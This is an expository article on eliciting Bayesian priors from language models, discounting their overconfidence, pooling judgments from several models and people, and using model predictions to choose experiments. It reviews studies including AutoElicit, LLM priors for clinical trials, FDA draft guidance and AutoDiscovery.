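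A power suits a model that is overconfident by a similar factor every time. If the model is usually about right but sometimes badly wrong, a mixture fits its record better. The analyst can calculate m₁ and m₀ for each earlier procedure, using the model's prior and the trial results, and choose the w that maximises the total of

ln(w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₀)

This is the log score of the mixture's predictions. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter* uses the same kind of score to choose a power before a study begins.

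Twenty procedures can't determine w precisely. If the model's prior was clearly right for ten and clearly wrong for ten, the best estimate of w is 0.5, but anything from about 0.28 to 0.72 is plausible. Raising w across this range only moves the posterior mean from 0.60 to 0.67.

Choosing the discount after seeing the result would defeat its purpose. Suppose the laboratory will adopt the procedure if the probability that it works more than half the time is at least 95%. After six successes in ten, that probability is 73% with the flat prior and 94.7% with a power of 0.25. An analyst who wants the procedure adopted could raise the power to 0.30 and get about 96%, and the prior would still look heavily discounted. The weight in a mixture also changes after the result, but by a formula that the analyst fixed beforehand. Choosing the starting weight afterwards would let the analyst influence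 the decision in the same way.

### What priors from models have achieved

Capstick and colleagues built AutoElicit for linear prediction models, in which each feature, such as how often a person wakes at night, has a coefficient for its effect. They took one system instruction and one question, had a language model reword each of them ten times, and combined the versions into 100 prompts. Each prompt produced a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coefficient θ. The prior is a mixture of the resulting normal curves:

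p(θ) = Σ π_k × N(θ | μ_k, σ_k²)

where the weights π_k sum to one. On their private data on urinary infections, this prior reached the same peak accuracy as a standard normal prior with about 15 labelled cases, 220 days earlier in the study. That is a real saving when each label requires a urine sample and a health professional. On the heart disease data, though, GPT-3.5 often returned a standard normal prior itself, so it brought no improvement.

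They also tried giving GPT-3.5 examples in the prompt and letting it update on them itself. Its implied posterior was close to the one Bayes' rule gives on the diabetes data, but not on the heart disease data. This supports asking a model only for the prior and calculating the posterior separately, at least with models of that generation.

In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for one moderately informative and one weakly informative set of priors for datasets on heart disease and concrete strength. In the moderate sets, the models got the direction of every effect right, for example that adding water weakens concrete. The widths were much less reliable. For heart disease, many of the moderate priors were too narrow, and all three models assigned higher confidence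 to the moderate set than to the weak one. ChatGPT and Gemini centred their weak priors on zero, which left out the information about the direction of effects that their moderate priors contained.

Which set of priors was better also depended on the dataset. Claude's weak priors were closest to the heart disease data by Riegler and colleagues' measure, while Gemini's moderate priors were closest to the concrete data. That measure treats the data as the standard, but 46% of the people in the heart disease dataset had the disease, far more than in the general population. None of the priors significantly improved predictions, but the datasets were large enough to outweigh any prior's influence.

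Beating a standard normal prior is a weak test, because analysts can already estimate a sensible width from the data. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared models' priors with the best of several zero-centred priors whose widths are estimated from the data. One test used New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen. With 20 sales, the model's prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8%. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100.

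They then wrote down a selection rule that picked 18 more problems. With 20 observations, the model's prior was better on six, by 1.7 to 7.4%, and made little difference on eight. It was worse on four, by 8.8 to 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets with misleading descriptions, which a careful analyst might have avoided. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger model might do better.

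Zou and Liu also tested ways to limit the damage. One keeps the model's centres but ignores its widths and estimates a common variance from the data. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, the estimate is

τ² = average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's centres − σ²/n

or zero if that is negative. The term σ²/n is the part of the gap that noise would produce by itself. In a test with random true coefficients, which no model could have known, this reduced the harm from a wrong prior about four-fold compared with using the model's own widths. The cost was small: where the model's centres were good, predictions were 0.5 to 2.5% worse. But the method uses the same data to set the prior and to update it, and its 90% intervals contained only 33 to 71% of the true coefficients. It also needs several coefficients to average over, so it offers little help with a single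 success rate.

Another approach was an all-or-nothing switch, which used the model's prior only if the prior's centres were closer to a rough estimate from the data than zero was. On one air-quality dataset, the switch accepted the prior every time, even though the prior made predictions 17.5% worse. At its worst, the switch did 13.9% worse than the best choice in hindsight, while a robust mixture never did more than 7.5% worse.

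### The claim of 66 fewer patients

Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, applied the idea to side effects in a prostate cancer trial. The data covered 468 patients at 125 sites, all from the trial's control group. Their model has three levels:

- The number of side effects in each patient at site j follows a Poisson distribution with average λ_j.
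- The site averages λ_j follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β.
- Each of α and β has an exponential prior, and a language model supplies its rate.

The baseline used exponential priors with rates of 0.1 from an earlier analysis. Arai and colleagues scored each prior by the log of the probability that the model using it assigned to data from patients at unseen sites, so higher is better. In their results table, five of the twelve combinations of language model, prompt and randomness setting scored higher than the baseline, one scored the same and six scored lower. This contradicts their report that every prior from a language model beat the baseline.

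The claimed saving in data comes from a second experiment with the best combination. The language model's prior scored −4.093 with 80% of the training data (262 patients), while the baseline scored −4.103 with all 328. The paper concludes that the prior could reduce the number of patients needed by 66. But the difference of 0.01 is less than a tenth of the variation between repeated runs, and the paper reports no baseline score for the smaller dataset. The language model's prior scored −4.094 with all 328 patients, so the last 66 added no measurable improvement, and the baseline might well have scored about the same without them too.

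Even a clear improvement in this score wouldn't show that a trial could enrol fewer people. Trials need enough patients to detect a difference between treatments, and this experiment had no treatment group.

### What a regulator would want to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is open to Bayesian trials and says they may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients. In 2022, it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a phase 3 analysis that formally included data from a phase 2 trial.

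The FDA's requirements for an informative prior are hard to meet with a language model. In its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, the agency asks companies to specify the prior in advance and describe every source they considered, including those they left out. Companies should also show that they did not select studies for being favourable, and the information should typically come from data on individual patients. Nobody can provide this for whatever training text led a model to answer "Beta(18, 2)". The draft doesn't mention priors from AI, but it does allow formal expert elicitation to help decide how much prior information to borrow, after consultation with the agency. A company would probably have more success using a model to find earlier trials and then building the prior from those trials' data.

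Regulators also worry about approving drugs that don't work. The laboratory's 95% rule shows how the choice of prior affects that risk:

| Prior | Successes needed in ten | Chance of adoption if the true rate is 0.5 | Chance of adoption if the true rate is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| Power of 0.25 | 7 | 17% | 88% |
| Beta(18, 2) | 2 | 99% | over 99% |

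With the full prior, the laboratory would adopt a procedure that failed eight times out of ten. The mixture prior prevents this, but leaves the laboratory no more likely to adopt a good procedure than if it had never asked the model. The power prior does make adopting a good procedure more likely, but the laboratory would make exactly the same decisions if it kept the flat prior and lowered the required probability from 95% to 88%.

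Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, note that if false positives are strictly controlled, prior information generally can't improve the chance of detecting a real effect. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) cites a proof that, for a broad class of tests, this limit holds even when the discount on the prior information adapts to its observed conflict with the data.

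The FDA draft doesn't treat that as a reason to reject informative priors. It argues that it is inconsistent to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what happens when there is no effect. The company and the agency can agree not to hold the trial to the usual false-positive rate, but the conclusions then depend heavily on the prior being accurate. If the prior comes from a language model, the model therefore needs a good record on similar questions.

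### Weak priors and small samples

A sceptic would use a weak prior and rely on the data. With plenty of data, the choice of prior barely changes the estimate. After 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the posterior mean is 0.60 with a flat prior and 0.61 with a Beta(18, 2) prior, so the laboratory has little reason to risk using the model's answer.

The reply is that people ask for priors precisely because they have little data. A flat prior isn't neutral then, since it treats a success rate below 10% as no less likely than one above 90%, even if no comparable procedure has ever done so badly. The possible gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a prior has mean m and counts for S observations. If the true rate is p, the posterior mean after n trials has an average squared error of

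[n × p(1−p) + S² × (m−p)²] / (n + S)²

The raw success rate has an average squared error of p(1−p)/n. With ten trials, the posterior mean under a Beta(18, 2) prior has a smaller error if the true rate is between about 0.69 and 0.97. Under Beta(4.5, 0.5), that range widens to between about 0.55 and 0.99. So even a badly overconfident prior can improve the estimate once the analyst has discounted it.

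But ten trials are also too few to show whether the true rate lies in that range. More elaborate safeguards have the same weakness. In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) combine prediction models that use a language model's advice with others that ignore it, and weight them by their accuracy on held-out data. They prove that the result comes within a margin of the best possible combination, and that this margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The margin is ten times as large for ten cases as for 1,000, so the guarantee is weakest when data are scarce, which is when a prior could help most.

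Outside evidence about the model can justify a weight that ten trials can't confirm. If the 20 earlier procedures show that the model's priors should get a quarter of their stated weight, the laboratory has good reason to use Beta(4.5, 0.5). Without such a record, the flat prior is the better choice for the main analysis. The laboratory can report the model's prior as an alternative to show readers how far it would have moved the estimate.

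## Combining the judgments of several models and people

A laboratory that has a record for one model can build another for a second model, or for its own technicians. It then needs an opinion pool, a rule that combines several probability distributions into one. Suppose one source gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that the new procedure succeeds in more than 80% of trials, and another gives it 0.9. Depending on the rule, the combined probability could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.93. The right rule depends largely on how much the two sources' information overlaps.

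### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that sum to one:

P(A) = w₁ × P₁(A) + w₂ × P₂(A)

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average, so with equal weights it combines 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.75. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. The analyst raises each source's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities of the claim and its negation sum to one. With equal weights, the claim gets √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.735 and its negation gets √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, so the pooled probability is 0.735/0.935, or 0.79. For a yes-or-no claim, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. If any source gives a probability of exactly 0, the pooled probability is also 0, regardless of the other sources.

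Both earlier ways of discounting a model's prior are pools of this kind. Mixing Beta(18, 2) with a flat prior is linear pooling, and raising the density of Beta(18, 2) to a power of 0.25 is logarithmic pooling with a flat prior weighted 0.75. The logarithmic pool of two beta priors averages their parameters, so Beta(18, 2) and Beta(6, 2) with equal weights give Beta(12, 2).

In the linear pool, the combined probability of a claim depends only on the probabilities the sources give that claim. The logarithmic pool lacks this property. Suppose the analyst splits "80% or less" into "50 to 80%" and "below 50%". One source divides its 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.04, and the other divides its 0.1 into 0.01 and 0.09. The logarithmic pool's probability for "more than 80%" rises from 0.79 to 0.86, though neither source has changed its own probability for that claim. The linear pool still gives 0.75.

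The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose everyone agrees that a new result is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If both sources update first, their probabilities fall to 0.14 and 0.50, which average 0.32. If the analyst averages first and then updates, the answer is 0.25. The logarithmic pool gives 0.29 in either order. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, under certain technical conditions, it is the only pool for which the order never matters. The linear pool gives the same answer in both orders only if its weights are updated too. Here the less confident source's weight would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and the other's fall to 0.3, because the less confident source predicted the new result better.

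*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) organised the many competing rules into a taxonomy. No rule has every desirable property. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem that, for questions with more than two possible answers, only linear pools both treat each claim separately and keep any opinion that all the sources share. A linear pool with fixed weights gives different answers depending on when the evidence arrives, so an analyst who wants the timing not to matter has to give up one of those two properties or let a single source decide everything.

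The theorem also rules out giving a source more weight on the parts of a question where it has the most expertise, because the pooled probabilities might then not sum to one. Weights can differ between questions that have no logical connection.

Linear pooling also may not preserve independence, even when every source agrees on it. Suppose one source gives each of two reagents a 0.9 chance of working, another gives each a 0.1 chance, and both treat the reagents as independent. An equal-weight linear pool gives each reagent a 0.5 chance, but it gives a 0.41 chance that both work, rather than the 0.25 that independence would imply. Dietrich and List doubt that this is always a fault, and the result seems reasonable here. If one reagent works, the optimistic source was probably right, so the other reagent is more likely to work too.

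### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a coin example to show that the best way to combine forecasts depends on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each correctly says that the coin is two-headed with probability 2/3. The best combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

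With different flips, averaging goes wrong in a consistent way:

| The two flips | Forecasts | Average | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Heads, tails | 2/3 and 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but their average is too low when the coin is probably two-headed and too high when it has landed tails once and so must be fair. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

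The reason takes one line of algebra. For a calibrated forecast p of an outcome y (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), the covariance of p with y equals the variance of p. If the average m of two calibrated forecasts were calibrated, it would satisfy the same equation. Instead,

Cov(m, y) − Var(m) = Var(p₁ − p₂) / 4

The right side is positive whenever the forecasts differ, so the outcomes vary more strongly with the average than they would if the average were calibrated. The more the forecasters disagree, the more underconfident the average becomes.

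Language models are usually overconfident about quantities, so the linear pool's tendency to widen distributions, otherwise a flaw, is useful. Suppose two models estimate a success rate at 60% and 80%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The linear pool has a standard deviation of about 11 points, because it includes the disagreement between the models. The logarithmic pool is centred on 70% and still has a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging the models' quantiles gives the same narrow curve, in line with the general result in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) that quantile averages are sharper than the linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, think the linear pool's widening helps explain why it often works well in practice.

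However, the linear pool widens only when the models disagree. If both models had given 80% because they were trained on the same papers with inflated results, the pool's standard deviation would still be 5 points. An analyst with a good set of past questions can correct the pool's width directly, for example with the beta-transformed pool that Gneiting and Ranjan analyse, which adjusts the pooled distribution to fit the outcomes of those questions.

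### Pushing the average toward 0 or 1

Forecasters often correct an underconfident average by extremizing it, which means moving it toward the nearer of 0 and 1. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Satopää and colleagues describe how this practice developed through trial and error, and they show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

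The formula for the number of independent sources that a group is worth can supply the power. This works if the sources are calibrated and equally good, if their log-odds follow a bell curve for true claims and another for false ones, and if about half the claims are true. For two sources it is 2/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between their log-odds among claims with the same outcome. The logarithmic pool of 0.6 and 0.9 has odds of 3.67, which become:

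| Correlation r | Power | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

With a power of 2, the analyst multiplies the two sources' odds. Dietrich and List derive the same two extremes from their axioms: multiplication when the sources' information is private, and a geometric average when it is shared.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reports that the average forecast of teammates who work closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. Language models are more like the teammates, because they are trained on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues also found that the most accurate models make especially similar mistakes. If two models both give a probability of 0.9 because of the same ten papers, extremizing their average by squaring the odds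 would turn a reasonable 0.9 into nearly 0.99. An exponent that worked well for a crowd of human forecasters is therefore a bad default for a panel of models.

Extremizing can also move a probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a laboratory is screening hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and two sources with separate evidence both assign one of them a probability of 0.3. This is well above the base rate, so each source has evidence in favour of the hypothesis. Counting both pieces of evidence raises the probability to 0.62, whereas pushing 0.3 toward the nearer extreme would lower it to 0.16. The analyst should push away from the base rate, which is 0.5 only when true and false claims are equally common.

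### Weights that allow for shared errors

So far the sources have been equally good. Winkler's 1981 model, published in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, handles sources that differ in accuracy and make related errors. In its simplest form, each source's estimate is the true value plus an error, and the errors follow a joint bell curve with a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds each source's error variance, and the other entries show how much each pair errs together. With a flat prior, the best combination is a weighted average with weights

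w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The variance of the result is 1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1).

Suppose two models each estimate success rates with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A technician has a typical error of 12 points, but the technician's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each model's.

| Sources | Weights | Typical error of the combination |
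|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 10.0 |
| Two models | 0.50 each | 9.5 |
| One model and the technician | 0.60 and 0.40 | 8.0 |
| Two models and the technician | 0.31 each and 0.37 | 7.8 |

With all three sources combined, the technician gets more weight than either model despite being the least accurate. Adding the technician to the first model cuts the error four times as much as adding the second model does.

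The technician can easily lose that independence by reading the models' estimates before answering. If the correlation then rises to 0.7 without any gain in accuracy, the technician's weight falls from 0.37 to 0.09.

Averaging the three estimates equally would also give a typical error of 7.8 points, so the optimal weights gain almost nothing here. The correlations matter much more for the width of the pooled prior. An analyst who treated the three sources as independent would report a standard deviation of 6.1 points, but the typical error would be 8.0, so the prior would count for about 1.7 times as many observations as it should.

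#### Negative weights

The formula can produce strange weights when the errors of two sources are highly correlated. Suppose two models have typical errors of 10 and 13 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The weights are then 1.49 and −0.49. If the better model estimates 80% and the worse one estimates 70%, the combined estimate is 85%, which is higher than either.

The worse model can get a negative weight because the two models mostly make the same errors, and the worse model makes them on a larger scale. When its estimate is 10 points below the better model's, both have probably been pulled down, so the truth is probably above both. This reasoning is valid if the covariances are exactly right, but an analyst has to estimate them. If 20 earlier procedures give a correlation of 0.8 between the models' errors, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92. Over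 that range, the worse model's weight goes from 0.23 to −0.66.

Winkler found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources. Equal weights avoid this instability because nobody has to estimate them, which probably explains part of their good record. Clemen (1989) reviewed the forecasting literature and concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. A sensible compromise is to assume that every pair of sources has the same correlation. If the sources are also about equally accurate, the weights are equal and the correlation affects only the width of the combined distribution.

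### Performance weights for language models

Roger Cooke's method weights each source by its record on seed questions and ignores correlations between sources. In July 2026, Zheng and Zhang tested a version of this method on language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. They call it Cooke weighting, but they replace Cooke's calibration and information scores with each model's average log score on seed questions from the same subject. A model's weight is proportional to the exponential of that average, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. They then combine the models in a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probabilities.

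They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and tested the pool on the rest. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, the harder of their two exams:

| Method | Accuracy with three strong models | Accuracy with seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal average | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| One overall weight per model | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Separate weights for each subject | 88.0% | 87.8% |

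Performance weights made little difference when all the models were strong. On the easier exam, every method of combining the three strong models scored about 94%. The weights were probably close to equal. If Zheng and Zhang had calculated them from the models' overall scores on MMLU-Pro, the weights would have been about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24.

With seven models of mixed quality, the weights raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over an equal average, but only enough to match the best single model. The weighted pool made fewer confident mistakes, giving a wrong answer more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model. The equal average did just as well on this measure, so the weights don't explain the improvement. One would expect it from linear pooling, which tends to give less extreme probabilities.

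The largest gains from weighting came when some sources were unreliable. Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, an equal average was right 67% of the time, compared with 85% using one overall weight per model and 89% using separate weights for each subject. This was an easy case because the artificial models failed on the seed questions in the same way they failed later. A real model that does well on exam questions but badly on new experiments would keep its high weight.

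A single overall weight per model can also undervalue a model that is expert in only one subject. When the artificial models were each expert in one subject and unreliable elsewhere, overall weights got 88% of business questions right, while an equal average got 98%. Separate weights for each subject got all of them right, but these need enough seed questions. With seven real models, subject weights did slightly worse than overall weights when there were only five seed questions per subject (85.9% against 86.5%) and slightly better when there were 50 (87.4% against 86.8%).

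### A floor under the error

No set of weights can remove a mistake that every source makes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how much error remains when a panel judging true-or-false statements grows without limit. In their model, each panel member has a hidden score for each statement:

Z = √ρ × U + √(1−ρ) × ξ

U is a component that all the members share, such as how misleading the statement is, and ξ is each member's own luck. Both follow standard bell curves. A member answers wrongly when its Z falls below a threshold, which determines its error rate ε. With endlessly many members, individual luck averages out, but the majority is still wrong whenever U is low enough. The error of the best possible combination of their answers therefore approaches

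Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below z. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the floor is 6% for ρ = 0.3, 13% for ρ = 0.55 and 17% for ρ = 0.8. Clemen and Winkler had found a similar limit for numerical estimates in 1985.

Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 models on medical exam questions that they had turned into true-or-false statements. The floor applies exactly only to equally good models with equal correlations, which these were not, but combining them still helped little. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, and so was a combination of the five most accurate. Choosing five models by how much new information each added reduced the error to 16.3%.

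The selection method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer, given the answers already collected. On the medical questions, this produced a panel of strong models, most of them from different developers. A rival method that put more emphasis on avoiding redundancy picked a model with 66% accuracy second, and its panels levelled off at an error of about 17.3%. Being different isn't enough to make a weak source useful, though diversity is valuable among good sources.

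Using all the models increased the error, which the theoretical floor doesn't explain. The researchers' combination rule had to learn what each possible pattern of answers meant. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but 12 can produce 4,096, and there were only about 6,700 statements to learn from. On general-knowledge questions, the error fell to 14.1% with six models, then rose to 17.1% with all 13. An equal average avoids this problem because it has nothing to learn. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates and correlations may differ for newer ones.

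### Mixing people and models

People are attractive additions to a panel of models because they may make different mistakes. An identity for the Brier score shows how different those mistakes have to be. If a human forecaster's average Brier score is H, a model's is M, and D is the average squared difference between their probabilities, then a mixture that gives the model a weight w scores

(1 − w) × H + w × M − w(1 − w) × D

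A lower score is better, so disagreement always improves the mixture's score relative to the weighted average of the two scores. The analyst can measure D before any outcomes are known.

When the two sides are equally accurate, any disagreement makes the mixture better than either. At Metaculus in summer 2026, professional forecasters and a team of the best bots had almost identical scores. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which has the same property, so a simple average of the two teams' forecasts could not have done worse than the average of their scores. How much better it would have done depends on how often the teams disagreed.

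Spiro's older models were much less evenly matched with people. Gemini 1.5 Pro's Brier score was 0.098 worse than the human forecasters'. An equal mixture would beat the humans alone only if D exceeded twice that gap, or 0.196, which means the model's and humans' forecasts would typically have to differ by more than 44 percentage points. A very small weight on the model would help if the typical difference was above 31 points. Both differences are large, so the humans were probably better off ignoring the model or giving it little weight.

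In the test by Sehwag and colleagues, models did better on the experiments that specialists considered predictable. A laboratory could therefore let a specialist set the weight on the model's prior for each question, instead of averaging the specialist's guess with the model's. If the model's prior is mixed with a flat prior, for example, its weight might be 0.6 for questions that the specialist considers answerable and 0.1 for the rest. The laboratory could check these weights on past questions with the same ratings.

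### Equal weights, performance weights or one model

The choice depends on how much the analyst knows about the sources:

| Rule | When to use it | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The sources are about equally good, or there is no useful record | That no source is much worse than the rest |
| Performance weights | The sources differ widely, or some may be unreliable | Each source's scores on at least 15 or so seed questions from the same field |
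| One best model | The others are clearly weaker and rarely disagree with it in a useful way | Which model is best, and how far the others differ from it |

Twenty earlier procedures can be enough to identify a terrible source, but ranking two good models takes a much longer record. Suppose two models' average Brier scores really differ by 0.02, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The analyst would need about 225 independent questions before the gap was twice its standard error.

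Whichever rule sets the centre of the pooled prior, the analyst has to make the prior wide enough to allow for shared errors. In the example with two models and a technician, a laboratory with only 20 earlier procedures could reasonably drop the second model and give the other model and the technician equal weight. The typical error would be 8.2 points, compared with 8.0 for the ideal weights on the same two sources. If the laboratory isn't sure that the correlation between their errors is as low as 0.1, it could assume 0.5 and set the prior's standard deviation to 9.5 points.

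## Using model predictions to choose experiments

A model's bad judgment does the most lasting harm when it determines which procedures a laboratory tests, because the laboratory never runs the trials that would have corrected it. Suppose a laboratory has 200 new procedures to consider and can test only 40. The model gives each of the other 160 a 2% chance of beating the current procedure, so the laboratory expects to miss about three good ones. If 15% of them are actually better, it misses 24, and nothing in its results reveals the mistake. Those results may even look excellent, because they cover only the procedures the model rated highly.

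Automated research systems constantly have to choose which experiments to run, because language models can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them. Some systems choose the ideas with the largest expected gain, while others choose experiments whose results could change the model's predictions.

### Rewarding surprise

AutoDiscovery searches a dataset for interesting hypotheses without a research question from a person. As Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues explain in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), it repeats these steps:

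1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data and an analysis that could test it.
2. The system asks the model 30 times, with some randomness, whether the hypothesis is true. If k replies say yes, the prior is Beta(1 + k, 31 − k). With 27 yeses, that is Beta(28, 4), which has a mean of 0.88.
3. The model writes code for the analysis and the system runs it.
4. The system shows the model the results, asks 30 more times, and adds the new replies to the old ones. If only two now say yes, the posterior is Beta(30, 32), with a mean of 0.48.
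5. The mean has crossed 0.5, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise and earns a reward of 1. If the mean had stayed on the same side, the reward would be 0.
6. The system chooses an earlier hypothesis to build on and starts again.

For the last step, it gives each branch of related hypotheses the score

average reward + C × √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the branch it grew from, and C is a constant. The average reward favours branches that have produced surprises, and the other term draws the search back to neglected ones.

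AutoDiscovery tests every hypothesis it selects, which checks these priors against data. The untested hypotheses are those in abandoned branches and those the model never generates.

Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, this search found 5 to 29% more surprises than simpler strategies. Surprise was measured against the model's own predictions, and the search is rewarded for the same measure, so the result shows that it is good at finding results that differ from those predictions.

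### What a shift in belief measures

The same model supplies the hypothesis, the prior and the interpretation of the results. A large shift from the prior could mean that the data contain something new, but it could also mean that the prior left out a well-known fact or that the model's analysis was wrong.

Surprising results are also more likely to be false alarms. Suppose that one in ten of the hypotheses the model doubts is true, and that its analyses support 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Then 64% of the supported hypotheses are true. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were shifts from belief to disbelief, and some of those may have occurred only because the dataset was too small to show a real effect. Annotators who checked 175 analyses of one dataset judged about 98% to be valid and faithfully coded, but a valid analysis can still give the wrong answer.

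Random variation in the replies could also produce surprises. If all 60 replies were coin flips, unaffected by the results, about a third of hypotheses would count as surprises under the original rule, because a small change is enough, for example from 16 yes and 14 no before the results to the reverse after them. Agarwal and colleagues later replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the size of the change. They also replaced the yes-or-no question with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans only moderately toward a hypothesis may answer yes nearly every time.

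Agarwal and colleagues compute the posterior in step 4 by adding the replies GPT-4o gave before and after seeing the evidence, rather than using the later replies alone, because the later replies seemed not to reflect the model's prior. GPT-4o gave the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan a probability of 0.96, but only 0.51 after reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Adding the replies gives 0.74, a compromise that isn't obviously right, since exactly balanced evidence should leave the probability of a yes-or-no claim at 0.96.

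Analysts can now choose how much weight to give the later replies. If 27 of 30 replies are yes before the analysis and 8 of 30 are yes after it, the mean falls to 0.58 with equal weights, which isn't a surprise under the original rule. If the later replies count double, the mean falls to 0.48, which is a surprise under that rule.

The best evidence that these shifts are meaningful is that they often match human surprise. Agarwal and colleagues recruited annotators with graduate degrees in technical fields, who were surprised by 67% of what surprised the model. The figure was 11% when the system instead asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising and used the answer as the reward. Comparing the model's beliefs before and after a result therefore predicts what will surprise people much better than asking for its opinion. But surprise is a poor substitute for importance, since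 the annotators found the hypotheses from the belief-shift search no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches.

### Surprises that earlier findings implied

AutoDiscovery elicits each prior without taking its earlier findings into account. If it counts as a surprise that income predicts savings in a survey, it can count the same result among women as another surprise, and the result among men as a third.

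In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. They now counted a surprise only if the average reply moved by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of surprises fell by about 37.5%, and they describe that 37.5% as spurious because earlier findings had already implied them. This is a net figure, because showing the model earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but also created new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, by moving its prior away from the eventual result.

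Experts were more reluctant than the model was to call a surprise spurious. They agreed that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). They saw only five earlier findings for each surprise, which may explain part of the gap. The model may also have given the earlier findings too much weight, as GPT-4o did with the facts about health.

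The search found about 31% more of the surprises that remained after this update when the researchers changed how it chose hypotheses to test. They removed near-duplicates, skipped hypotheses for which earlier findings had already moved the prior by more than 0.2, and preferred those least like anything tested before. Rewarding only the remaining surprises didn't help the search find more of them. If the earlier evidence was weak, the new selection method may skip a hypothesis that deserves a second look.

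### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Machine learning is a convenient field for testing whether models can predict results, because the experiments run on computers and produce a score. In 2025, models without special training seemed to do poorly at this. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which of two published methods had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time, but after training on 6,000 earlier comparisons it was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs of methods from natural language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%.

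The untrained models were probably better than they looked. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25% under that rule, not 50%.

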